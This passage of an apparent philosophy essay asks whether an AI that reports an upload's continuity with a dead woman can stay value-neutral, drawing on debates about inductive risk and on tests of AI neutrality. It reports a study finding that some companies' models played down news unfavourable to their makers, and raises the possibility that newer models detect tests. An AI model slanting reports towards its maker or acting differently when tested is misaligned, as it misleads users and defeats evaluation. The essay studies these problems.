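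Statements without value judgment can therefore have practical effects. But the dialogues included rules for judging identity, and a continuity report would leave those rules out. For instance, the version that identified with its weights learned the rule "You end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere". Hao and Ho didn't test what happens when a model learns only which weights, processes and preferences continue.

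The results are also weak evidence about human readers. Training changes a model's parameters, while the sister can read a table, disagree with it and ask for another. The models were answering questions about themselves, whereas she is deciding about someone else. The models also made their choices in hypothetical scenarios. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so another training run might have produced different effects.

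### Neutral content and neutral effects

A report is neutral in content if it makes no claim, stated or implied, about what is valuable. It is neutral in effect if its wording, order and emphasis don't push readers towards one verdict. "The building is on fire" is neutral in content, although it makes people run. They run because they already want to live, so the speaker hasn't made a value judgment for them. Similarly, if the sister learns that A has lost Maria's honesty and decides that A isn't Maria, the report may only have told her a fact she considers important.

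But if two reports contain the same facts and lead her to different verdicts, the difference must come from how the developers arranged or worded the reports, since her values haven't changed. Williams's two versions are supposed to work this way, although the larger study suggests that the effect on most people is weaker than he expected. A reporter could influence listeners like this without containing any value judgment, and its developers might not know about it.

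Developers can check a report's content by reading it, but to check its effects they need to know who else will read it. Opening with character might help D with readers like Strohminger and Nichols's participants. It should make no difference to a convinced animalist, who would look for the column about Maria's body wherever it appeared. Developers could show the same table to two groups, with memory first for one and character first for the other, and compare their verdicts. If the groups disagreed, the developers would know that the order mattered, but not which group it had misled, because every table has to put some column first.

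## Does a value-guided choice of facts make the report a value judgment?

Developers who put memory in the table's first column and decide to leave out A's voice are guessing at what readers care about, but the table may still contain only facts. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar case, in which a scientist advises a government and tries not to make the government's moral choices.

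Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, first set aside a common argument much like the complaint about the choice of columns. The argument was that scientists make value judgments because they have to choose which problems to study. The usual reply was that this choice comes before the research and is not part of it. Rudner doubted that the reply would hold up, but he still found the argument "utterly too frail". He wanted to show that scientists make value judgments in the course of doing science.

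### How sure the reporter has to be

Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain. Before accepting one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

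The entries in the sister's table raise the same problem. A has 950 memories by stipulation, but a real reporter would have to estimate the number. Suppose it examines the 1,000 memories one by one. It gives a probability of 0.99 that A has each of the first 900, 0.8 for each of the next 50, and 0.3 for each of the last 50. To print a single count, it has to decide how probable a memory must be before it counts. Let p be the probability that A has a certain memory, c₁ the cost of counting it if A lacks it, and c₂ the cost of leaving it out if A has it. Counting the memory has the lower expected cost when

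(1 − p)c₁ < pc₂, which means that p > c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

If the first mistake is three times as bad as the second, the threshold is 0.75 and the count is 950. If it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 0.95 and the count is 900. A is the same in both cases.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgment, but concluded from this that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician who might inoculate a child needs a higher probability than a veterinarian who might inoculate a pet monkey. If a scientist simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer may suit only one of them. Both can make their own decision if the scientist gives them the probability instead.

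In the same way, a judge who might punish A for a crime it remembers could insist on 0.95, while the sister, who wants to know what she and A can talk about, might settle for 0.75. The reporter can serve both by listing the three groups of memories with their probabilities. It could also give the expected number of memories, 946.

Rudner anticipated this move. He wrote that a scientist who states that a probability is 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.8, and so must have judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't much resemble science. Textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them probabilities.

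An AI reporter may escape this regress more easily than a scientist. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an honest answer has to match the probabilities in the reporter's own model, and the reporter could in principle read these off without first accepting that they are correct. But somebody still has to decide when to stop analyzing the scan. Another hour of analysis might move one of the 0.8 probabilities to 0.99 or to 0.1, and whether that hour is worth spending depends on what an error would do to the family.

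The reporter also has to give the family the probabilities in a form they can use. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. If the sister's table has room only for whole numbers, or the reporter must choose between "likely" and "very likely", it will have to round, and then it needs a view about whether overstating or understating the probability would be worse.

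### Doubtful slides and safe sentences

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is one of the later critics who find value judgments well before anyone states a probability. Her best-known example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Researchers also had to choose a level of statistical significance and decide whether to assume that low enough doses are harmless. If pathologists tended to see tumours in doubtful slides, regulators might shut down useful businesses needlessly, but if they tended not to, people might go on breathing in a poison.

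An examiner of A also faces doubtful cases, like the slides. If A remembers the wedding but puts it in the wrong town, the examiner has to record that memory as present, absent or altered before the reporter can work out any probabilities. Douglas thinks values may help settle how much evidence is enough, but wanting a conclusion to be true is never evidence for it. So a clinic that sells uploads should not treat its wish for A to be Maria as a reason to count the wedding as present.

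The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks advisers can avoid such choices by hedging. They can report the range of readings of an ambiguous slide instead of picking one. They can try several models, vary the significance level, or move a disputed assumption into an "if" clause. With enough hedging, he argues, a claim becomes as safe as "coal burns" or "Africa is larger than Australia", which people rely on in every kind of decision. He treats as exemplary the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its writers, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the highest level, writers should give a probability distribution. At the lowest, they may say only that scientists understand the process poorly.

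A hedged report on A would say that it has 950 memories if a probability of 0.75 is enough to count a memory and 900 if the threshold is 0.95, or that it has kept 9 traits under a strict rule and 16 under a lenient one. Douglas replies that somebody must still judge that a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this is a moral judgment because it assumes any remaining error isn't worth worrying about. That may be true of the probabilities of 0.8. But Betz seems right about the sentence with the two memory counts, since anyone with the probabilities can check it by arithmetic.

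Hedging can make a report less useful, though. "A has between 0 and 1,000 of Maria's memories" can't be wrong, but it is too vague to help anybody. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that the hedging defence violates a reasonable principle against passing the buck, under which scientists with a relevant judgment ought to offer it. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* supports hedging in a narrower range of cases, where the plain claim depends on standards that the public doesn't widely share. This would cover the traits, because relatives may disagree about how much less generous someone can become and still count as generous. It wouldn't cover the brain in B's skull, so if the sister asks whether that is the brain Maria had, the reporter should say yes.

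### Choosing from somebody else's list

Even a perfectly hedged report doesn't settle who decides which options the family considers. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, propose that experts on environmental policy should work like mapmakers. The experts explore alternative routes, with the consequences and side effects of each, and policymakers choose one. According to *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, the IPCC similarly presents governments with a range of options without telling them which to pick.

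Havstad and Brown (2017) object in *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* that this hands over the decision too late. By the time policymakers see the map, experts have already decided which routes to explore and which side effects to trace, so policymakers can choose only from the routes the experts drew. *Climate science advice and values*, a case study of the same model of advice, also concludes that deferring the choice doesn't avoid the problem.

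Suppose the reporter tells the executor that he can give Maria's house to A or keep it for B, and accurately describes what would follow from each. The executor might never think of putting the house in trust for all four. Everything he read was true, and he made the final decision himself, but the reporter had already made part of it for him by choosing which options to list. The conditional answers that helped the reporter stay neutral between theories of persons have the same weakness, because a family can only work through the conditions the reporter includes.

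*Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023) treats framing a problem and formulating possible policies as roles that scientists take on besides research. This suggests a way to accept what Havstad and Brown say and still allow for factual reports. Whoever frames the executor's choice may be making a value judgment, but the figures the executor reads still contain none.

### Weber's question and Nagel's anaemic animal

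The sociologist Max Weber defended social science along these lines. Nobody can study everything, so researchers study the small part of reality that is significant to them, and their values determine which part that is. But Weber thought that, as scientists, they should neither approve nor disapprove of what they find. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science (not the Nagel who reviewed Swinburne's book), added that values guide what researchers study in every science. If we weren't human, we might have no interest in how a human body keeps its temperature constant, but that doesn't weaken a physiologist's evidence about it.

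Nagel also thought that people use "value judgment" for two different things. To decide whether an animal is anaemic, an investigator compares its red cell count with the normal count. This takes some judgment because the standard is somewhat vague: the normal count varies with age and altitude. Nagel called this a characterising judgment. Someone who says that anaemia is a bad condition makes an appraising judgment. The investigator can judge that the animal is anaemic without judging that its condition is bad, but anyone who makes the second judgment must be able to make the first.

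"A has 950 of Maria's 1,000 memories" characterises A. People who count in the same way must reach the same number, whether they think memory is everything or worthless. "Enough of Maria has survived" appraises A. Nagel's distinction applies even when the rules for counting traits are disputed, because 9 and 16 are both correct, each by its own standard.

The names of the traits are harder to deal with, since "kind" and "cruel" both describe and appraise. Nagel discussed a critic's claim that a purely factual account of a concentration camp, without the word "cruel", would be absurdly roundabout, because any reader could see that the acts were cruel. Nagel granted that social scientists often express disapproval when they use such words. But so do physicists when they call a pump inefficient, and he saw no reason to think that the description can't be separated from the appraisal. The reporter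 could tell the sister how often A mocks people in distress and let her decide whether that is cruel. Such a report would be possible, though longer and perhaps stilted.

Dressel's definition of value-free science in *Inductive risk* includes a similar boundary: scientists should, as far as possible, avoid significant moral or political judgments "when making genuinely scientific choices". Deciding that the sister should hear about memories doesn't look like a scientific choice, so the values behind it wouldn't make the figures less value-free, though they might make the report as a whole less so.

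### A true report about a destroyed brain

In another version of the case, the scan that produced A destroyed Maria's brain, and B, C and D don't exist. The sister asks whether A is Maria. The reporter replies that A has 950 of Maria's memories and 12 of her traits, that the memories came from Maria through a reliable process, and that A has been asking after the children. It doesn't mention that the scan destroyed Maria's brain. The reporter's sentences are all true and all characterise, so they pass Nagel's test. But if the sister doesn't know how scans work, she may go home thinking that Maria is asleep in a hospital bed.

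She reasonably takes the silence about the brain to mean that there is nothing to tell, because people who answer a question normally include anything that bears heavily on it. The reply therefore implies that nothing it leaves out would matter much to her. This claim is true or false, just as the count of memories is, but its truth depends on what she cares about. A follower of Parfit might think the fact about the brain unimportant, while an animalist would think it the only important fact in the report.

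The one-sided report is therefore value-laden in Arbital's sense, because nobody could check its implied claim without information about the sister's values. That alone doesn't make it a value judgment by the reporter. A reporter that correctly predicted what she would want to know, and told her, would have described her values without adopting them, much as an anthropologist can describe a taboo without observing it. But if the developers left out the brain because they themselves considered brains unimportant, or because the clinic wanted a satisfied customer, their own values would have determined what she heard. The report's wording could be the same whatever their reason, so she couldn't discover the reason by checking the sentences.

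Weber's defence fits this case badly. His researcher chooses a question and publishes it with the answer, so readers can see what the research doesn't cover. Here the sister had already chosen the question, and the reporter answered different ones. If the report had been headed "A's psychological links to Maria", she would at least have known to ask about the body. Blackwell's theorem implies that leaving out the brain can't help a reader who understands the report and has time to read it all, but we can't infer from it whether the developers had a good reason for the omission.

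### Models that go easy on their makers

Selection that serves a company's interests does happen. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether language models play down controversies about the companies that made them. They gathered 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Their 25 prompts included one asking for a summary, one asking whether the article left out something important, and others asking for advice, such as whether to boycott the company. Other models rated the responses from 1 to 5 for language, content and completeness, and Finke and Casper averaged the three ratings.

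A favourable answer about a company may be correct, so the researchers compared each company's models with other models on the same stories, and with themselves on stories about other companies. On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to all other companies.

| Maker of the models | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
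|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are far too large to be due to chance, and the other three give no evidence of partiality. Finke and Casper don't know whether the companies intended the partiality, caused it by accident, or trained models that developed it on their own. Each of the four companies' newest model was its least partial, which may reflect progress or may mean that newer models are better at noticing tests.

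The study doesn't isolate the kind of omission that misled Maria's sister, because the scores combine tone and opinion with completeness. Some of the partiality probably took other forms. For instance, Anthropic's models expressed doubt about whether a story was genuine in 22% of responses about Anthropic and 9% of responses about other companies. But the results show that a model's presentation of a story can lean towards its maker too slightly for anyone to notice in one conversation, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of responses to find it.

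Their method would suit a continuity reporter whose developer also sells scans. Testers could give the reporter equally damaged uploads from its developer and from a competitor, then check whether its reports feature the damage as prominently for both. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, already treats "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of steering users, alongside manipulation and concealing relevant facts.

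Nagel knew that values could distort research without anyone intending it. He approved of asking researchers to declare their values, but thought this was a nearly unattainable ideal, since people are unaware of many of their own assumptions. He put more trust in criticism by investigators with different values. Families who consult copies of a single model have less of that protection, since every copy has the same biases, as Finke and Casper point out. They suggest that journalists and researchers consider using models from more than one company. Maria's family could do this too, although the models might share assumptions about which relations matter.

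### Whether "memory" covers A at all

Nagel's investigator already knows what anaemia is, but a reporter describing an upload may have to apply "memory" to something unlike anything people had in mind when they learned the word. The Alignment Forum post whose discussion produced the mirror-image dog example gives a general argument that no system could do this safely without information about human values.

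The argument concerns a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer in every case in some set C. People can answer it perfectly in a smaller, easy set E, and developers train a reporter on those answers. The argument assumes that a successful method would always produce a reporter with two properties. The first is that the reporter never says yes when the answer is no, though it may say no when the answer is yes. The second is that it says yes in at least one case outside E, and the first property ensures that this answer is correct.

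The developers can now add the new case to the easy set and train another reporter. If B₀ is the set of cases where the first reporter answers yes, and B₁ is the set where the second does, there are no wrong answers in B₀ ∪ B₁ either. The developers can repeat this as long as they can find a predictor whose computations contain what the next reporter needs. If they always can, nothing stops the process before E includes all of C, when every answer is correct, but the argument doesn't prove that the process would get that far.

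This would be a surprising result from a limited set of easy examples. The post describes a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have extended their categories in several ways, and they chose one that suited their goals. A system that extended human concepts to every new case would have to make such choices the way people would want. A system that stopped extending a concept in time would have to know when the concept no longer served people's purposes. Both seem to require knowledge of human values, but the training examples contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear how the system would have acquired that knowledge.

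The best objection in the comments is that the meaning of C changes during the argument. At first C contains only cases with a clear answer, but by the end it seems to include cases like the foreign pilot, where the question itself is unclear. The larger C is, the less reason there is to assume that developers could always find a suitable predictor. If C keeps its original meaning, the surprising result disappears, because the reporter never has to extend a concept according to anyone's goals. Another commenter pointed out that many cases have a clear answer that people can't find out for themselves, and work on eliciting latent knowledge is mainly about these cases. The reply was the mirror-image dog, a case in which a system would have to know what people value in order to know when to stop. A third commenter asked why a reporter couldn't just answer the easy questions and a few of the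 hard ones. The reply was that avoiding the problem requires denying that there is a true answer, that the reporter generalises, or that it stays safe, and that none of these is easy to deny. But someone who wants the reporter to leave the unclear cases alone only has to deny that every case has a true answer, which doesn't seem like much to give up.

The objection succeeds against the general argument, and it favours the continuity report, since "Is Maria's brain in B's skull?" has a clear answer in many cases where "Is this Maria?" does not. But it doesn't guarantee that every column stays clear. Suppose 300 of A's 950 memories never come to mind unprompted, but are in an archive that A can search if somebody asks about them. People have never had to decide whether that counts as remembering. The reporter could say that A has 650 memories of the usual kind and 300 in the archive, which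 would be true whatever anyone valued. But A's memories differ from Maria's in many other ways, including the file format, and most of these differences don't deserve a separate line. To pick out the archive as worth mentioning, the reporter or its developers must know something about why people care whether they are remembered.

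## How can a reporter leave the choice to the person who asks?

After the developers decide which facts about A are worth mentioning, the reporter still has to put them into an answer. Suppose Maria's sister has asked whether A is Maria. The reporter can avoid a plain yes or no in at least four ways, and each leaves the sister a different choice.

### A table that admits its gaps

The simplest answer is the original table with a note about what it leaves out:

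> A has 950 of Maria's 1,000 memories and 12 of her 20 traits. It came from a scan and has neither her brain nor her body. The table gives the same details for B, C and D. It leaves out beliefs and plans, which you can ask about, and consciousness, which I can't detect. It includes no verdict on whether any of them is Maria.

This lets the sister decide how much weight to give memory compared with character or a living brain. But the developers still choose the table's columns and which gaps to mention, since nobody can list everything a table leaves out. If the note mentions three gaps, she may conclude there are only three.

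*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes eight ways for AI systems to approximate political neutrality. This table would probably count as "avoidance", which means giving related information without directly answering the question. Suppose someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and a model replies that the current share is 30%. The reply is true, but some people would think the model endorses 30%. Similarly, the sister might take "950 of 1,000" as a polite way of saying yes.

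### Verdicts with conditions attached

The reporter could instead give a verdict for each theory:

> On the physical criterion, A is not Maria. On the wide psychological criterion, it is.

Here the sister chooses between theories, not between weights. The answer is short and clear, but its second sentence is wrong on most versions of that criterion. They add that nobody else may be continuous with Maria in the same way, and C is. A correct version has to be longer:

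> If being Maria requires having enough of her living brain, A is not Maria. If it requires psychological continuity with any reliable cause, and that no other being has the same continuity, A is still not Maria, because C has it too. If A and C can each continue a person who shared Maria's life, both could be called Maria.

Developers who write conditional verdicts therefore decide which theories to include and how to fill in their details. Like the policymakers Havstad and Brown describe, the sister can choose only from the options the experts give her.

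Fisher and colleagues call this kind of answer "reasonable pluralism", a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. They warn that a long list of views can overwhelm people, and that presenting views side by side can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one. The sister may also never have thought about criteria of identity. She could start from wanting A to be Maria and choose whichever theory implies it. That does little harm if the question is empty, but if there is a fact about whether A is Maria, this is a bad way to find it.

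### Asking what the answer is for

Since relatives, executors and judges need different facts, the reporter could ask before it answers:

> What are you trying to decide? If it's about the house, you probably need to know that B is alive. If you're wondering whether to visit A, I can tell you what it remembers about you. If you aren't deciding anything, I can describe what has continued and what hasn't.

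The sister now chooses the purpose, but the reporter still has to match facts to it and may do so badly. She may also be grieving, with nothing to decide, and find it cold to get a question in reply. Or she may have a purpose she doesn't want to disclose.

Another worry is that each relative will get a different report. Fisher and colleagues distinguish two policies that bear on this. A system with "uniform neutrality" gives much the same answer whoever asks, which they write as

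M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L),

where M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are what the system knows about two users. A system with "reflective neutrality" takes on the bias of each user, somewhat as a therapist repeats a patient's own thoughts back to them.

A reporter can ask what the answer is for and still be uniformly neutral. If the sister says she is deciding about the house, her statement becomes part of x, and an executor who said the same thing should get the same answer. But if the reporter guesses from her old messages that she longs for A to be Maria, and therefore reports the memories first, it is responding to K.

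### Conclusions that hold under every weighting

A reporter can also state only what doesn't depend on the sister's weights, and tell her where they start to matter:

> A is at least as continuous with Maria as C is, however you weigh the relations in this table. Whether A or B ranks higher depends on how much a living brain and body matter to you.

The sister chooses all the weights, but the developers still choose the list of relations and decide to count every memory equally, so "however you weigh" is a stronger claim than it may seem. This answer is the most cautious of the four and the least informative, because it ranks only one pair.

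The reporter can do better by asking one rough question. Suppose it asks whether memory matters to her at least as much as character, and she says yes. Let w be memory's share of the weight she gives to memory and character together. On those two relations, A leads D by 0.85w − 0.30, and C leads D by 0.75w − 0.35. When w is at least one half, both leads are positive and A's is larger, so the three uploads rank A, C, D. None of the three has the brain or body, so no weight on those can reverse this order, and only B's place is still open.

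The person asking has stated a preference instead of a number, which people probably couldn't give. The most useful way to rank the four beings seems to be to ask her a rough question and then tell her what follows from her answer. This doesn't help her if she doesn't want a ranking or if the relation she cares about isn't in the table.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the company's current rules on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that approaching questions objectively remains a strong default, though users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. So if the sister asks for an animalist's answer, a reporter that follows this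 rule can tell her that B is Maria and A isn't. It shouldn't choose Parfit's answer for her because it thinks she would like that better.

The new version also covers predictions about what people would decide if they thought harder. A model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or more time to think, and can raise these points, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already made the predicted choice (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under this rule, a reporter that predicts the sister will accept A within six months couldn't use that prediction as a reason to tell her today that A is Maria.

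Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach probably relies more on the model's own judgment about when a verdict would be presumptuous. It may handle unforeseen cases better, but it gives a family less of a fixed rule to check an answer against.

Requiring a reporter to be objective doesn't determine which of the four answers it should give. Olson could sincerely say that "B is Maria" is the objective answer, since on his view it is a biological fact. Parfit would think the table more objective, because it leaves out what he regards as a choice of words. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a family would need some way to test a reporter's behaviour.

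### Tests of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues tested four models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first decided how models should answer each type of question, for example by answering directly about voting procedures and universal human rights but giving several viewpoints on matters of political opinion. Then they had GPT-4o label the models' answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with its labels 75% of the time.

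GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of the political opinion questions, which counted in its favour. Claude gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of the questions about universal rights, which counted against it because the researchers thought those questions deserved a direct answer. Anyone using this test on an AI reporter would first have to decide whether "Is A Maria?" is more like a question about voting procedures or one about tax policy, and philosophers disagree about that. The test could show whether a reporter follows its developers' policy, but not whether the policy is neutral.

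In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask people on opposing sides of an issue whether they approve of a response, rather than choosing the right kind of answer in advance. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval from the two sides. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

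The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten prompts on each from Reddit posts. Some prompts were neutral and others were angry or partisan. Five models each answered every prompt as they would by default. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. 7,434 participants stated their own positions on four issues and rated one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

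| Response | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the neutral response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

Grok's default answers pleased the two sides almost equally, but the balanced answers pleased both more. That is why the definition requires approval to be high as well as equal. A refusal to answer, for example, could show no slant and still get low approval from both sides.

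On average, people lost little by reading a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. The loss was much greater on some issues and reached 26% for conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute such large losses to people objecting to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". A convinced animalist could feel the same about a conditional verdict that gives Parfit equal space.

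Part of this method would work for identity. Researchers could show the four answers about Maria to people with different views of persons and see which answer they all accept. The definition allows more than two groups, so believers in souls could have their own. But sorting people into groups would be harder than for gun control. Nichols and Bruno's results suggest that many people favour psychology when asked what a future self needs, but not when asked who will feel the pain. The same person might therefore be put in different groups depending on which question was used to sort them.

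Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Approval from both sides is a sensible standard for an answer about carbon taxes. But if identity is a further fact, or a biological one, every group could approve of a false answer about it.

Stray and colleagues suggest that needing approval from opponents will encourage factual accuracy. This is plausible if each side can catch the other's errors, but with an upload, neither side may be able to tell whether the figure of 950 is right. Developers who trained a reporter to win approval could easily end up with what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator. It would be safer to check the facts by other means first, and then use approval to compare wordings.

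### Would Maria delegate to A?

Christiano and colleagues suggest a different way to leave hard questions to people. Their narrow reporter can say whether someone is fed and unharmed, but not how good the long-term consequences of an action are. So they propose to use its reports to choose who should judge those consequences:

1. A person compares the possible people who could exist tomorrow, with the help of honest reports about what has happened to each, and picks the one they would most like to make later decisions.
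2. That delegate picks another from the same range of possibilities. The delegate doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict the choice.
3. The process repeats many times, ideally with wiser and wiser delegates.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

Each choice concerns only the near future. Suppose the AI could either lock a door or leave it open, and one of the two resulting versions of you misses a meal. You don't need to know anything about the distant future to prefer the version who ate. Christiano and colleagues expect most people to pick a near-future version of themselves, because they trust people similar to them. But anyone may pick somebody else, for example if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely.

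Before her scan, Maria could have used such reports to compare A with B by asking "Would I delegate to this?" instead of "Is this me?" Nobody would mistake her answer for a discovery about what persons are. Olson and Parfit could disagree about whether A is Maria and still agree that she would trust A with her savings. She could even compare A with the other candidates without settling whether a scan that destroyed her brain would kill her.

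But delegating to someone is different from surviving as that person. Maria might trust her sister with money more than she trusts herself, yet she wouldn't survive just because her sister did. She might also expect to live on with dementia as someone she wouldn't trust with a bank card. Her choice of delegate would help the executor, but she couldn't use it to decide whether to look forward to A's first holiday, nor could her sister use it to decide whether to grieve.

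A chain of delegates also raises a problem like the one in Reid's story of the general. Maria may trust A, A may trust a slightly bolder version of itself, and so on, until the last delegate is someone Maria would never have chosen. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could add up in this way, but answer that people already run the same risk, since their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. This answer is reasonable for ordinary lives, in which character usually changes slowly, but an upload that could edit its own character might change more in an afternoon than most people do in decades.

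Two of their safeguards are relevant to uploads. One is to separate the person who judges a possible future from the people living in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making those people easy to please. If someone outside that future did the judging, a clinic couldn't improve A's prospects as a delegate by building A to be contented.

They also want a presumption in favour of conditions like those humans are adapted to. Their example is an unfamiliar atmosphere that slowly drives people mad, without symptoms anyone would notice in time. No human has adapted to the conditions an upload lives in, so this presumption would tend to favour B, though B's injury counts against B. This caution may be sensible, but it gives extra weight to the living body without any argument about identity.

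### When A and B would choose differently

If Maria names A as her only delegate, A could make decisions about B's medical care even if B objects. If she names B, B could have A switched off. She might avoid the worst of this by letting each decide what happens to it, but they would still have to share her money.

Suppose that she names both, and that they rate three uses of the money from 0 to 1:

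| Use of the money | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for A | 1 | 0.2 |
| Care for B | 0.3 | 1 |
| Half for each | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If Maria gives A's ratings a weight of q and B's a weight of 1 − q, the servers score 0.2 + 0.8q, the care scores 1 − 0.7q, and an even split scores 0.7. The split wins if q is between 3/7 and 5/8, the care wins below that range, and the servers win above it. So Maria still has to judge how much each delegate counts. She also has to decide how to compare their ratings. At equal weights the split wins, but if Maria doubles A's ratings because A's feelings are twice as strong, the servers win.

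Christiano and colleagues face a similar problem because the future is uncertain. In their fuller version, a person chooses a probability distribution over delegates, and a randomly selected delegate evaluates the next distribution. They believe the delegates' preferences can be combined, though they admit that doing so is not straightforward. However, their delegates belong to different possible futures, while A and B exist at the same time and can both object to the result.

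The proposal also relies on predicted choices, and OpenAI's rules forbid a model from treating those as decisions. Christiano and colleagues reduce the conflict by having the AI mostly keep people safe and preserve their options until they have decided for themselves. Once A and B both exist, a reporter can ask them what they would choose about the money, so it has even less need to predict their answers.

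### When somebody has to decide

A judge, a surgeon or a family may not be able to wait. Suppose the clinic will delete A on Friday unless a court rules that A is Maria. If the reporter withholds a verdict and the judge does nothing, the deletion will go ahead. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. Here the stronger side is the clinic, because it gets its way if nobody acts.

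The objection is right that withholding a verdict has effects, but it doesn't follow that the reporter should supply one. A judge can order the clinic to wait without ruling on who A is. If the law does make the case depend on identity, the judge can adopt a criterion and give reasons for it, and the losing side can appeal. A reporter's "yes" would rest on a criterion that its developers had chosen, and every court that consulted the same model might receive it. The reporter can still say what will happen if nobody decides:

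> I'm not giving a verdict on whether A is Maria. If nobody acts before Friday, the clinic will permanently delete A. Keeping A for another month would cost $2,000 and leave the decision open.

This answer still emphasizes what nobody can reverse, and a judge who cared only about B might object that the $2,000 should pay for B's care. But unlike a bare table, it makes the default visible.

In an emergency, the decision can't wait even a month. If B is unconscious and needs surgery tonight, and A insists that it is Maria and refuses consent, the surgeon needs a rule made earlier. Maria might have left written instructions naming A, B or her sister to decide. The reporter could then say whom she named, and the choice of who decides would be Maria's. If she left no instructions and the hospital has no policy, someone on duty will have to choose. The reporter should first tell that person what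 they need to know tonight, such as B's chances with and without the operation, and leave the count of A's memories for later.
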